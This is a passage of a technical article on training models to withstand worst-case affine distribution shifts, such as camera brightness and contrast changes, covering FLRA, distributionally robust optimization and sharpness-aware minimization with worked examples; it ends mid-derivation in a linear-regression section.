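# Training against worst-case affine distribution shift: how it works and what it protects against

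## Affine changes in data and training for the worst case

Training against worst-case affine distribution shift is a method for keeping a machine-learning model accurate when new data differ from the training data by a simple, systematic distortion. The usual example is two cameras pointed at the same scene, one of which may return a brighter picture with less contrast. A model that learned to recognise objects from one camera's pictures can then do worse on the other's.

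To a model, a picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel (or three, for red, green and blue). Write the list as a vector $x$ with $d$ entries. A change of contrast multiplies every entry by a factor $\alpha$, and a change of brightness adds a constant $\beta$. The documentation of OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, lists the two parameters as gain and bias. Both changes are cases of

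$$x \;\to\; \Lambda x + \delta,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $\delta$ a fixed vector. A function of this form is an affine map. For contrast and brightness, $\Lambda$ has $\alpha$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and every entry of $\delta$ equals $\beta$. White balance needs a different factor for each colour. Blur fits as well: each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixel and its neighbours, so $\Lambda$ has nonzero entries off the diagonal. Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, proposed this map as a model of how devices distort their data, and trained classifiers against the worst map within set limits.

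Differences between real cameras can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *HeteroSwitch*, Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024) used nine smartphones to photograph the same images on a monitor in a dark room, then trained on one phone's pictures and tested on another's. Accuracy fell by between 1.0% and 50.7%, and by 19.4% on average. Leaving out white balance at test time reduced accuracy by 56.0%, and leaving out the tone adjustment reduced it by 49.2%. White balance is affine, but the tone adjustment is a nonlinear curve, so an affine map can only approximate it.

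One remedy is to retrain the model for each device, which *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a paper on phone photography, describes as common in the industry. In that paper, fine-tuning on only 60 iPhone images raised a model's fidelity on iPhone pictures from 20.6 to 25.4 decibels. Retraining requires data from the new device, so worst-case training is for situations where nobody has such data yet.

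A two-pixel picture, with brightnesses 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to show what each part of the map does.

| Change | Rows of Λ | δ | (0.4, 0.2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Rotation | (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Shear | (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) |
| Offset | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3) |

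Scaling increases contrast by widening the gap between the pixels from 0.2 to 0.3. The offset brightens both pixels without changing the gap. The shear adds half of the second pixel's light to the first, roughly as when light bleeds across a sensor. The rotation mixes the two values while keeping the length of the vector. No camera does that, since the same matrix turns (0.2, 0.4) into (−0.08, 0.44), which includes a negative brightness. Affine maps are therefore a much wider class than camera faults, and it matters a good deal which of them the training allows.

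Image software often uses "affine" for geometric transformations, which move the pixel at coordinates $(u, v)$ to $A(u, v) + t$, where $A$ is a 2 × 2 matrix and $t$ a pair of numbers. Turning, shifting, resizing and slanting a picture are all of this kind, and six numbers describe any of them. Here the affine map $\Lambda x + \delta$ always acts on the brightness values of the pixels, so the rotation in the table does not turn a picture. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784 and $\Lambda$ alone has 614,656 entries. *Color Image Enhancement Using the lrgb Coordinates* (2015) also uses "affine" for changes to pixel values, namely changes of brightness and contrast.

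### What kind of shift an affine map causes

A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data that the model meets in use. For inputs $x$ with labels $y$ this is a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that changes:

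- Covariate shift: the inputs $P(x)$ change, while the relation $P(y \mid x)$ of label to input stays the same.
- Label shift: the label frequencies $P(y)$ change, while inputs with a given label look as before. A clinic in winter sees more influenza, with the same symptoms.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ does not. The same e-mail now counts as spam.

In an affine shift, all inputs from one source pass through the same affine map and keep their labels. Label frequencies cannot change, so this is not label shift and is usually classed as covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes changes in brightness and contrast in that category, along with a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

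The temperature example is an exact affine shift, since Fahrenheit is 1.8 times Celsius plus 32. But it breaks the definition, because a reading of 35 is a hot day in Celsius and a few degrees above freezing in Fahrenheit, so the probability of "hot" given a reading of 35 has changed. In general, if $\Lambda$ is invertible, the right label for a new input $x'$ is the one the old rule gave for $\Lambda^{-1}(x' - \delta)$. This matches the old rule's label for $x'$ only if the map doesn't change what an input means. Photographs nearly meet this condition, because a dim picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. When the meaning depends on the size of a number, no single model can be right on both scales, so worst-case training can at best produce a compromise.

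### Average loss and worst-case loss

A loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimization, looks for the model parameters $w$ with the lowest average loss on the $N$ training examples:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_j),\, y_j\big).$$

Nothing in this formula refers to data that look different. Researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier fail, and adversarial training is the best-known response. It replaces each example by the worst version of it within a distance $\varepsilon$:

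$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{\|u_j\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_j + u_j),\, y_j\big).$$

The "adversary" is the inner maximization. A typical program starts from a small random change $u_j$, computes how the loss varies with each pixel, takes a step that raises the loss, pulls the result back within distance $\varepsilon$, and repeats this several times. Then it updates the model on the altered examples. This finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

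Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts the worst case at the level of the whole distribution:

$$\min_w \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f_w(x), y)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions the designer wants to guard against. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how many newspapers a vendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand should stock. They also explain that later work moved away from sets defined by mean and variance because very different distributions can share both, so the worst case may be one that the data already rule out. Newer sets contain the distributions within some radius of the training data, and the designer can shrink the radius.

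Defining a radius requires a distance between distributions. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving the mass of one distribution to form the other. Suppose one distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and another has half at 1 and half at 6. If cost equals distance, moving 0 to 1 and 4 to 6 costs ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 1.5, while moving 0 to 6 and 4 to 1 costs 4.5. Any mixture of the two plans costs something in between, so the distance is 1.5. If cost equals squared distance, the better plan costs 2.5. Kuhn and colleagues take the square root of this, about 1.58, while Sinha and colleagues use the cost itself. Sinha and colleagues also give any change of label an infinite cost, so that the adversary cannot relabel examples.

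Other ambiguity sets leave every example where it is and change only its weight. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study sets of this type that limit how far the weights may move from equal. Take four examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, an average of 0.5. If the adversary may at most double a weight, it puts one half on each of the two hardest examples, and the loss becomes 0.9. Training then concentrates on hard cases, which helps when something already in the data, such as a minority accent in speech recordings, later becomes more common. But if every training picture is bright, no choice of weights produces a dark one. A Wasserstein ball does include distributions with dark pictures, because mass can move to places where the training data had none. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge this advantage but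 note that the resulting problems are much harder to compute. An affine shift moves examples, so reweighting does not cover it unless some sources in the training data already show the distortion.

### One map per example, per source or for everything

Wasserstein DRO is phrased in terms of whole distributions, but its adversary still treats each example separately. Instead of fixing a radius, charge the adversary $\lambda$ times the squared Wasserstein distance. The worst case then splits into one small problem per example:

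$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{z}\Big\{\ell\big(f_w(z), y_j\big) - \lambda\,\|z - x_j\|^2\Big\}.$$

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the same quantity as a search for a single function $T$ that moves every training point to its worst-case position. If $T$ can be any function, the two formulations are equivalent, because $T$ can send neighbouring points in unrelated directions. If $T$ must have the affine form $T(x) = \Lambda x + \delta$, the adversary has to apply the same $\Lambda$ and $\delta$ to every point.

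How many examples must share a map is the choice that governs everything else. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of allowed maps that includes the identity (no change), and let $L_j(T)$ be the loss on example $j$ after map $T$. With $n$ sources of $m$ examples each, there are three worst-case losses:

$$\text{whole dataset:}\quad \max_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j} L_j(T)$$

$$\text{per source:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{T_i \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{source } i} L_j(T_i)$$

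$$\text{per example:}\quad \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j} \max_{T_j \in \mathcal{T}} L_j(T_j)$$

Each is at least as large as the one above it, and all are at least as large as the ordinary loss. This is because an adversary that can choose a different map for each example can also choose the same map for all of them. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proved this ordering for additive changes $x + \delta$, and the same argument applies to affine maps.

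Two examples show the gap between shifting examples separately and shifting them together. Let $x = 1$ have label +1 and $x = -1$ have label −1, let the model output $x$ itself, and let the loss be $\max(0,\, 1 - yx)$. The ordinary loss is 0. An adversary that can shift each example separately by up to 0.5 moves both towards zero, which raises the average loss to 0.5. An adversary that must apply the same shift to both can raise the loss on only one of them, so the average is 0.25. If the adversary chooses one shift per source, the average loss is 0.25 when every source has equal numbers of both kinds of example, but 0.5 when each source has only one kind, the same as with separate shifts.

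A model that withstands a per-example adversary also withstands any shared map from the same set, but a strong enough per-example adversary can erase the picture altogether. The contrast change in the table moved (0.4, 0.2) a distance of 0.22. An adversary free to move each picture that far can also turn (0.4, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.3), a distance of only 0.14, which leaves nothing to recognise. Mummadi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in practice. Per-example training protected against shared changes but considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. When they instead made small groups of images share one change during training, accuracy fell by no more than 5%, while robustness to shared changes rose threefold in image classification and fivefold in labelling street scenes pixel by pixel.

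Reisizadeh and colleagues describe additive adversarial training as the special case $\Lambda = I$ of their model and conclude that their model gives more robustness. This is true when all examples from a source share the same additive change. But standard adversarial training lets the change differ between examples, which no single affine map can reproduce, so neither method is a special case of the other.

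The per-source version comes from federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) quotes a definition in which many clients solve a learning problem together under a central server, and each client keeps its raw data. In each round, according to Kim and colleagues, the server sends the current model to selected devices, each device trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. The clients can be phones or, in what *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) calls the cross-silo setting, organisations with a common aim. All pictures on a phone have usually passed through the same lens and software, so it is natural to assume one map per phone, and the server cannot inspect the pictures to correct them. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore gave every device its own worst-case map, with $\Lambda$ close to the identity and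 $\delta$ small. The idea also works without a network, on any dataset that records which camera, hospital or sensor each example came from.

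## The training objective: one worst-case affine map per data source

Reisizadeh and colleagues call their version of the per-source worst case FLRA, short for "Federated Learning framework Robust to Affine distribution shift". Let $x_{ij}$ be input $j$ of source $i$ and $y_{ij}$ its label, with $n$ sources of $m$ examples each. If one map moves all inputs of source $i$, the average loss there becomes

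$$R_i(\Lambda, \delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \ell\big(f_w(\Lambda x_{ij} + \delta),\, y_{ij}\big).$$

The first form of FLRA sets hard limits on the map:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \; \max\Big\{ R_i(\Lambda_i, \delta_i) \;:\; \|\Lambda_i - I\|_F \le \epsilon_1,\;\; \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon_2 \Big\}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so $\epsilon_1$ limits how far the $d^2$ entries of the map's matrix can differ from those of $I$ in total, and $\epsilon_2$ limits the length of the offset. Each source has its own maximization, but the outer minimization chooses a single model $w$ for all of them.

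For training, the paper replaces the limits by a price:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \; \max_{\Lambda_i,\, \delta_i} \; \Big\{ R_i(\Lambda_i, \delta_i) - \lambda\big(\|\Lambda_i - I\|_F^2 + \|\delta_i\|^2\big) \Big\}.$$

The adversary may now choose any affine map, but the objective penalizes it by $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the map's difference from the identity. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the adversary closer to the original data.

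A map that maximizes the penalized expression also solves a hard-constrained problem. Suppose $(\Lambda^*, \delta^*)$ is such a map for some model and source, and set the limits to $\epsilon_1 = \|\Lambda^* - I\|_F$ and $\epsilon_2 = \|\delta^*\|$. No map within these limits can cause a higher loss, because its penalty would be no larger and its penalized value would therefore exceed the maximum. But the maximization determines these limits, so they differ from source to source and change whenever the model does. Conversely, some limits may not correspond to any $\lambda$, because neural-network losses are not concave in the map. If the loss grows as fast as the squared size of the map, a small $\lambda$ makes the maximum infinite. This matters when interpreting the experiments, because Reisizadeh and colleagues trained with the penalty and tested against an adversary with hard limits.

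Several older methods are special cases, depending on what counts as a source and which maps are allowed.

| What counts as a source | Allowed maps | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Only the identity | Ordinary training |
| Each example by itself | Λ = I, any small δ | Standard adversarial training |
| The whole dataset | Λ = I, any small δ | Universal adversarial training |
| Each device | Λ near I, any small δ | FLRA |

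Universal adversarial training defends against a single pattern that raises the loss when added to every picture. If each example is its own source and $\Lambda = I$, the penalized form is the Wasserstein penalty of Sinha and colleagues. Letting $\Lambda$ vary too only increases how far the adversary can move each example. It can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon_1\|x\| + \epsilon_2$ in any direction, which is ordinary adversarial training with a larger radius for inputs with larger norms. The matrix restricts the adversary only when several examples share it.

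### The adversary's best map

For a fixed model, the penalized problem has a simple condition for the best map. Take one source and drop its index $i$. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, evaluated at the moved input $\Lambda x_j + \delta$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over the source's examples. Changing the offset by a small vector changes every input by that vector, so the derivative of the average loss with respect to $\delta$ is $\mathbb{E}[g]$. Changing the entry of $\Lambda$ in row $a$ and column $b$ changes input coordinate $a$ in proportion to $x_b$, so the derivative with respect to $\Lambda$ is the matrix $\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]$. The penalties contribute $-2\lambda\delta$ and $-2\lambda(\Lambda - I)$. At a maximum the totals are zero, which gives

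$$\Lambda - I = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]}{2\lambda}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{2\lambda}.$$

The paper's appendix has $1/\lambda$ where this derivation has $1/(2\lambda)$. The factor of 2 comes from differentiating a square, and Reisizadeh and colleagues used a step size of $1/(2\lambda)$ for the adversary in their experiments, which agrees with the derivation. The equations do not give the map explicitly, because $g$ depends on it. They have exactly one solution when $2\lambda$ exceeds the greatest curvature of the average loss as a function of the map, because the penalized expression is then strictly concave.

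Substituting the conditions back shows how far each example moves. Example $k$ is displaced by

$$(\Lambda - I)x_k + \delta = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_j\big[(x_j^\top x_k + 1)\, g_j\big],$$

so the push on one picture is a weighted average of the gradients of all pictures in the source, and pictures that resemble it (a large $x_j^\top x_k$) weigh more. A per-example adversary would use only the picture's own gradient.

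When $\lambda$ is large the map stays near the identity, and $g$ is close to the gradient at the original input. The loss then rises by about $(\|\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]\|_F^2 + \|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2)/(2\lambda)$. Half of that goes on the penalty, which leaves an added loss of about

$$\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]\|_F^2 + \|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{4\lambda}.$$

With hard limits, the corresponding quantity is $\epsilon_1\|\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]\|_F + \epsilon_2\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|$, which uses norms instead of squared norms. To first order, worst-case training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the averaged gradient terms $\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]$ and $\mathbb{E}[g]$.

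An adversary that adds a separate offset to each example, at the same price, gains about $\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2/(4\lambda)$. The average is now outside the square. For offsets alone, the difference between the two is

$$\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2,$$

the variance of the gradients across examples. If one picture's loss rises when a pixel gets brighter and another's rises when it gets darker, a per-example adversary exploits both, while for a shared offset the two effects cancel.

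For example, suppose the model for the two-pixel pictures from the previous section outputs the left pixel minus the right one. The label $y$ is +1 if the left pixel is brighter and −1 if the right one is. The loss is $\max(0, 1 - y \cdot \text{output})$, and $\lambda = 5$. The picture (0.4, 0.2) has label +1 and gradient (−1, 1), while its mirror image (0.2, 0.4) has label −1 and gradient (1, −1). The loss is linear in the relevant range, so the formulas are exact.

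| Adversary | What it does to (0.4, 0.2) | Added loss after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One map for a source with both pictures | (0.398, 0.202) | 0.002 |
| One map for a source with only the first picture | (0.28, 0.32) | 0.12 |
| A separate offset for each picture | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.10 |

In the mixed source, the offsets cancel completely, leaving a matrix that moves 1% of each pixel's light into the other. This is a faint blur, the only change that increases the loss on both pictures. In the source with only one kind of picture, nothing cancels, and the adversary reverses the order of the two pixels. It gains slightly more than the separate offsets do, because splitting the move between $\Lambda$ and $\delta$ reduces the penalty. Separate affine maps would also gain 0.12 on each picture. The example also shows that $\lambda$ only loosely determines a radius. With the same $\lambda$, $\|\Lambda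 - I\|_F$ is 0.02 in the first source and 0.063 in the second, and $\|\delta\|$ is 0 and 0.141.

### The map as a change of first-layer weights

Many networks begin with a fully connected layer, which computes $Wx + b$ from a weight matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$. Feeding such a network a moved input gives

$$W(\Lambda x + \delta) + b = (W\Lambda)\,x + (W\delta + b).$$

A network whose first layer has weights $W\Lambda$ and bias $W\delta + b$ would give the same output on the original input. So an adversary that applies one affine map to all the data could get the same effect by editing the first layer instead. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) uses the matrix part of this equivalence as the key step in relating a model's robustness to the shape of its loss. The equivalence fails if the adversary can choose a different map for each example, because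 the network applies the same first layer to every example.

The gradients correspond as well. Let $s$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. The chain rule gives $\nabla_W \ell = s x^\top$ for the weights, $\nabla_b \ell = s$ for the bias and $g = W^\top s$ for the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, build their analysis on this shared factor. Multiplying by $x^\top$ and averaging, with $L$ for the average loss on the unmoved data, yields

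$$\mathbb{E}[g x^\top] = W^\top \nabla_W L, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g] = W^\top \nabla_b L.$$

Ordinary training drives $\nabla_W L$ and $\nabla_b L$, the two quantities in the first-order penalty, to zero. If all the data share one map, the adversary therefore has no first-order gain once ordinary training has converged. It can still gain from the curvature of the loss, and this second-order gain is proportional to the square of the map's distance from the identity.

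A stronger conclusion follows for the penalized form. Let $w^*$ be a global minimum of the ordinary training loss. Applying an affine map is equivalent to changing the first layer, so no map can lower the loss at $w^*$. Maps can raise it, but if $\lambda$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh every such rise, the adversary's best option is to change nothing. The worst-case loss at $w^*$ then equals the ordinary loss. Since the worst-case loss is never below the ordinary loss, $w^*$ minimizes both. Worst-case training with a single map for all the data and a large $\lambda$ therefore returns a solution that ordinary training could have found, and at most selects among several equally good ones. The next section shows how large $\lambda$ must be for linear regression.

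### What several sources add

Let $L_i$ be the average loss on source $i$, and $L$ the average over all sources. With one map per source, the matrix part of the first-order penalty is $1/(4\lambda)$ times

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|W^\top \nabla_W L_i\big\|_F^2 = \big\|W^\top \nabla_W L\big\|_F^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|W^\top(\nabla_W L_i - \nabla_W L)\big\|_F^2,$$

and the offset part has the same form with $b$ in place of $W$. The first term on the right vanishes where ordinary training converges. The second is the variance of the sources' gradients, as seen through the first layer, and it vanishes only if the sources agree. This is where FLRA departs from ordinary training even when $\lambda$ is large: it penalizes models on which the sources pull the first layer in different directions.

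If $\mathbb{E}[g x^\top]$ and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ are zero for a source, no small affine map of its inputs raises or lowers its loss to first order. So although the adversary selects harmful maps, to first order it also pushes the model towards a state in which no contrast or brightness correction specific to one source would lower that source's loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a method for learning from several environments, has a penalty of the same form at the network's output instead of its input. It multiplies the output by a fixed number, 1.0, and penalizes the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to that number. The derivatives are zero when no environment's loss would be lower with a different multiplier.

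Reisizadeh and colleagues use a closely related quantity in their convergence proofs. They assume that the variance of the sources' gradients, over all the model's weights and with no map applied, stays below a constant they call the non-iid degree. By the derivation above, the objective pushes down the part of that variance that passes through the first layer.

The penalty does not depend on why the sources disagree. A counterexample in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) can be adapted to show this. Three examples have the same input, 1, and the labels 1, 1 and 0. The best logistic model multiplies the input by $\log 2$ and gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The three input gradients are nonzero but average to zero, so a shared adversary has no first-order gain, while a per-example adversary does. Now give two sources three such examples each. If both have the labels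 1, 1 and 0, the gradients cancel within each source. If one has 1, 1, 1 and the other 1, 0, 0, the pooled data and the best model are unchanged, but the average input gradients are −0.23 in the first source and +0.23 in the second, and the per-source adversary gains from both. The penalty then makes the model less confident, even though the inputs are identical and the sources differ only in label frequencies, not in camera or sensor.

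Opazo's example leaves some error on the training data, and large networks often leave almost none. If a model fits every example exactly, under a loss such as the squared error, each example's gradient is zero and even the per-example adversary has no first-order gain on the training set. Curvature then decides everything, and there the cancellation is weaker. With the loss $\tfrac12(f(x) - y)^2$, a shared map raises the loss of an exactly fitted model by about

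$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_x f(x) \cdot ((\Lambda - I)x + \delta)\big)^2\Big].$$

Squares cannot cancel, so the only remaining restriction is that one map must suit all the examples. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, the first-order part doesn't disappear entirely. Opazo perturbed the internal features of five trained image classifiers on 2,048 test images. When the change was 0.1% of the feature vector's length, the first-order part was typically about ten times as large as the curvature estimate used in a published robustness certificate.

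### Evidence from methods that perturb weights

If shared input maps are weight changes, research on perturbed weights should show the same patterns. The main method for training against such perturbations is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model to keep its loss low when an adversary changes the weights, in any layer, within a radius $\rho$. A minimum with this property is called flat, and one without it is called sharp.

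Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, compare one weight change shared by all clients with a separate change for each. They prove that the gap between the two worst-case losses is

$$\rho\,\Big(\sum_i p_i\|\nabla L_i\| - \|\nabla L\|\Big)$$

up to an error of order $\rho^2$, where $p_i$ is the weight of client $i$. The gap is zero when the clients' gradients point the same way, and large when big gradients cancel. In their example, two clients with losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$ share the model $w = 0$, which is optimal for the average. The ordinary loss there is 1/2. A shared change raises it to $(1+\rho^2)/2$, a pure curvature effect, while separate changes raise it to $(1+\rho)^2/2$, which includes a first-order term. This is the same difference as between one affine map for all data and one per source.

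An existing training method, FedSAM, gives each client its own weight change. *Generalized Federated Learning via Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares it directly with FedRobust, the algorithm that trains on FLRA, and describes the two as similar in idea, with FedRobust needing more computation and converging more slowly. The identity above shows more exactly how they are related. For a network with a fully connected first layer, FLRA is a variant of FedSAM that changes only that layer and penalizes the size of the input map instead of the size of the weight change. In a network of ReLU units, doubling the first layer and halving the second leaves the model's predictions unchanged but alters its sharpness as plain SAM defines it. FLRA's penalty stays the same because the input gradient depends only on the predictions.

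The number of examples that share a change matters in practice. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, study SAM with groups of $m$ randomly chosen examples, each group with its own weight change. For a simplified variant they derive that training behaves as if the loss had the extra term

$$\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr} V}{m}\Big),$$

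where $\operatorname{tr} V$ is the variance of single-example gradients. This accounts for an old observation about SAM: smaller groups generalize better, and a single change for the whole training set brings little or no benefit.

The $1/m$ factor also applies to affine maps. If the sources are only random samples from one distribution, their gradients still differ by chance, and the resulting penalty is $1/m$ of the variance across examples. An adversary step of size $1/(2\lambda)$ discards the previous map and fits a new one to the current batch, so the chance part of the penalty depends on the batch size. In the experiments of Reisizadeh and colleagues, each source has 5,000 examples, but a batch holds about 50 per source, based on the paper's count of 10,000 steps in 100 passes over the data. The chance part should then be about 100 times larger than if the map were fitted to all 5,000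 examples, where it would be negligible. Some of what FedRobust trains against may therefore be sampling noise instead of differences between devices.

The other extreme is to use a separate weight change for every example, which takes a lot of computation because each example needs its own gradient. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) approximates this with a single change per batch, computed after giving more weight to examples with large gradients and high curvature. The results come close to those of separate changes with little extra computation. The same reweighting could make a shared affine adversary less prone to cancellation, but the adversary would then no longer model a camera that affects all its pictures in the same way.

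*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He et al., 2024) measures how well training on changed weights (SAM) protects image classifiers against changed inputs. The attacks could alter each picture separately by a length of up to 32/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.4% after ordinary training and 25.4% after SAM, which also raised accuracy on clean pictures from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with the same type of change reached 57.5% under attack but only 64.2% on clean pictures. The paper also derives how much each method shifts a classifier towards the reliable feature in a simplified model with one reliable feature and many weak ones of strength $\eta$. Adversarial training with radius $\epsilon$ multiplies that feature's relative weight by $\eta/(\eta - \epsilon)$, which for small $\epsilon$ is an increase proportional to $\epsilon$.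 Weight perturbation multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac23\epsilon^2$. The cancellation argument predicts this first-order effect for separate input changes and second-order effect for weight changes.

Flatness also more directly limits how sensitive a model is to its inputs. For networks that fit every training example exactly, Ma and Ying prove that the average squared input gradient of the model's output is at most $\|W\|^2/\min_j\|x_j\|^2$ times the sharpness, measured as the sum of the loss's curvatures in all weight directions. In their experiments with two networks, the gradients with respect to inputs and to weights rose and fell together. The bound only partly explains this because, according to *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023), the factor multiplying the sharpness varies so much between training runs that sharpness and the bound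 can move in opposite directions.

Petzka and colleagues come closest to the affine case. They consider maps $I + rA$, where $A$ is a random rotation or reflection and $r$ is small. At a local minimum of the training loss, the loss rises by at most about $r^2\kappa/(2d)$ on average over such maps, where $\kappa$ combines the curvatures with the sizes of the weights. The bound has no term proportional to $r$, which agrees with the argument above. Because it averages over random maps, we can infer little from it about the worst one. The result also requires labels to stay the same when inputs move. In their synthetic experiments, flatness stopped predicting performance on new data once this condition failed. The same condition distinguishes the dim photograph from the Fahrenheit reading.

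### Weight decay, convolutions and batch normalization

The first-order gain vanishes only where the gradient of the loss itself is zero, and many training recipes stop short of that. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|W\|_F^2$ to the loss in order to keep the weights small. At convergence $\nabla_W L$ then equals $-\gamma W$ instead of zero, and even an adversary with one map for all data has a first-order move:

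$$\Lambda - I \approx -\frac{\gamma}{2\lambda}\, W^\top W.$$

This shrinks the inputs along the directions that the first layer uses most. Weight decay already keeps the weights smaller than the values that fit the data best, and shrinking the inputs acts like shrinking the weights further. Early stopping also leaves a nonzero gradient, but its direction is less predictable.

Convolutional networks are a larger exception, and Reisizadeh and colleagues tested only networks of this type. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so its weight matrix repeats a few numbers many times. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that every change of the filter still equals some change of the input, provided that the layer reduces the number of dimensions and its matrix has full rank. But some changes of the input,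 such as darkening only the upper left corner, do not equal any change of the filter, because they would need different filters at different positions. Training sets the gradient of the shared filter to zero, but not the gradient at each position, so the adversary can still make a first-order gain with maps that treat positions differently.

The layer can absorb most of the changes that motivated the method. A uniform change of contrast is equivalent to multiplying the whole filter by a constant, and a change of white balance to multiplying the filter's weights for each colour by a separate constant. A uniform change of brightness is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, except at the edges of the picture, where networks often pad with zeros. Applying a single change of any of these kinds to all data therefore has no first-order effect on a converged network. When each source has its own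 map, the adversary gains from these changes only to the extent that their effects differ between sources.

Batch normalization, which the tested networks also used, can remove even that. During training, it subtracts the mean of each filter's output over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. If it directly follows the first layer and the batch comes from one source, it cancels a uniform change of contrast or brightness almost entirely, however large the change. Such a change then barely affects the loss, so the adversary does not favor it and the model is not trained to handle it. After training, however, the layer normally uses averages stored during training, so it does not correct a picture from a brighter camera.

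## A linear model worked through by hand

For linear regression, the worst affine map has an exact formula. The model predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ as $w^\top x + b$, with one weight per input coordinate and an intercept $b$. The loss is the square of the residual $r = w^\top x + b - y$. After an affine map of the input, the residual becomes

$$r + u^\top x + s, \qquad u = (\Lambda - I)^\top w, \qquad s = w^\top \delta.$$

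The map has $d^2 + d$ entries, but the loss depends only on the $d + 1$ numbers in $u$ and $s$. An adversary that pays for the size of its map will therefore look for the cheapest map that yields a given $u$ and $s$. For the matrix this is

$$\Lambda = I + \frac{w\,u^\top}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \|\Lambda - I\|_F = \frac{\|u\|}{\|w\|}.$$

No matrix closer to the identity in Frobenius norm can produce the same $u$, because $\|u\| = \|(\Lambda - I)^\top w\|$ is at most $\|\Lambda - I\|_F\,\|w\|$. The shortest offset that produces $s$ is $\delta = s\,w/\|w\|^2$, with length $|s|/\|w\|$. So if the inputs are pictures, the adversary adds a faint copy of the model's weights to each one. The strength of the copy is $(u^\top x + s)/\|w\|^2$, which varies from picture to picture only through $u^\top x$.

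### The penalized worst case

Write $\tilde x = (x, 1)$ and $v = (u, s)$. The penalty $\lambda(\|\Lambda - I\|_F^2 + \|\delta\|^2)$ is then $\kappa\|v\|^2$ with $\kappa = \lambda/\|w\|^2$. If one map moves all the data, the adversary maximizes

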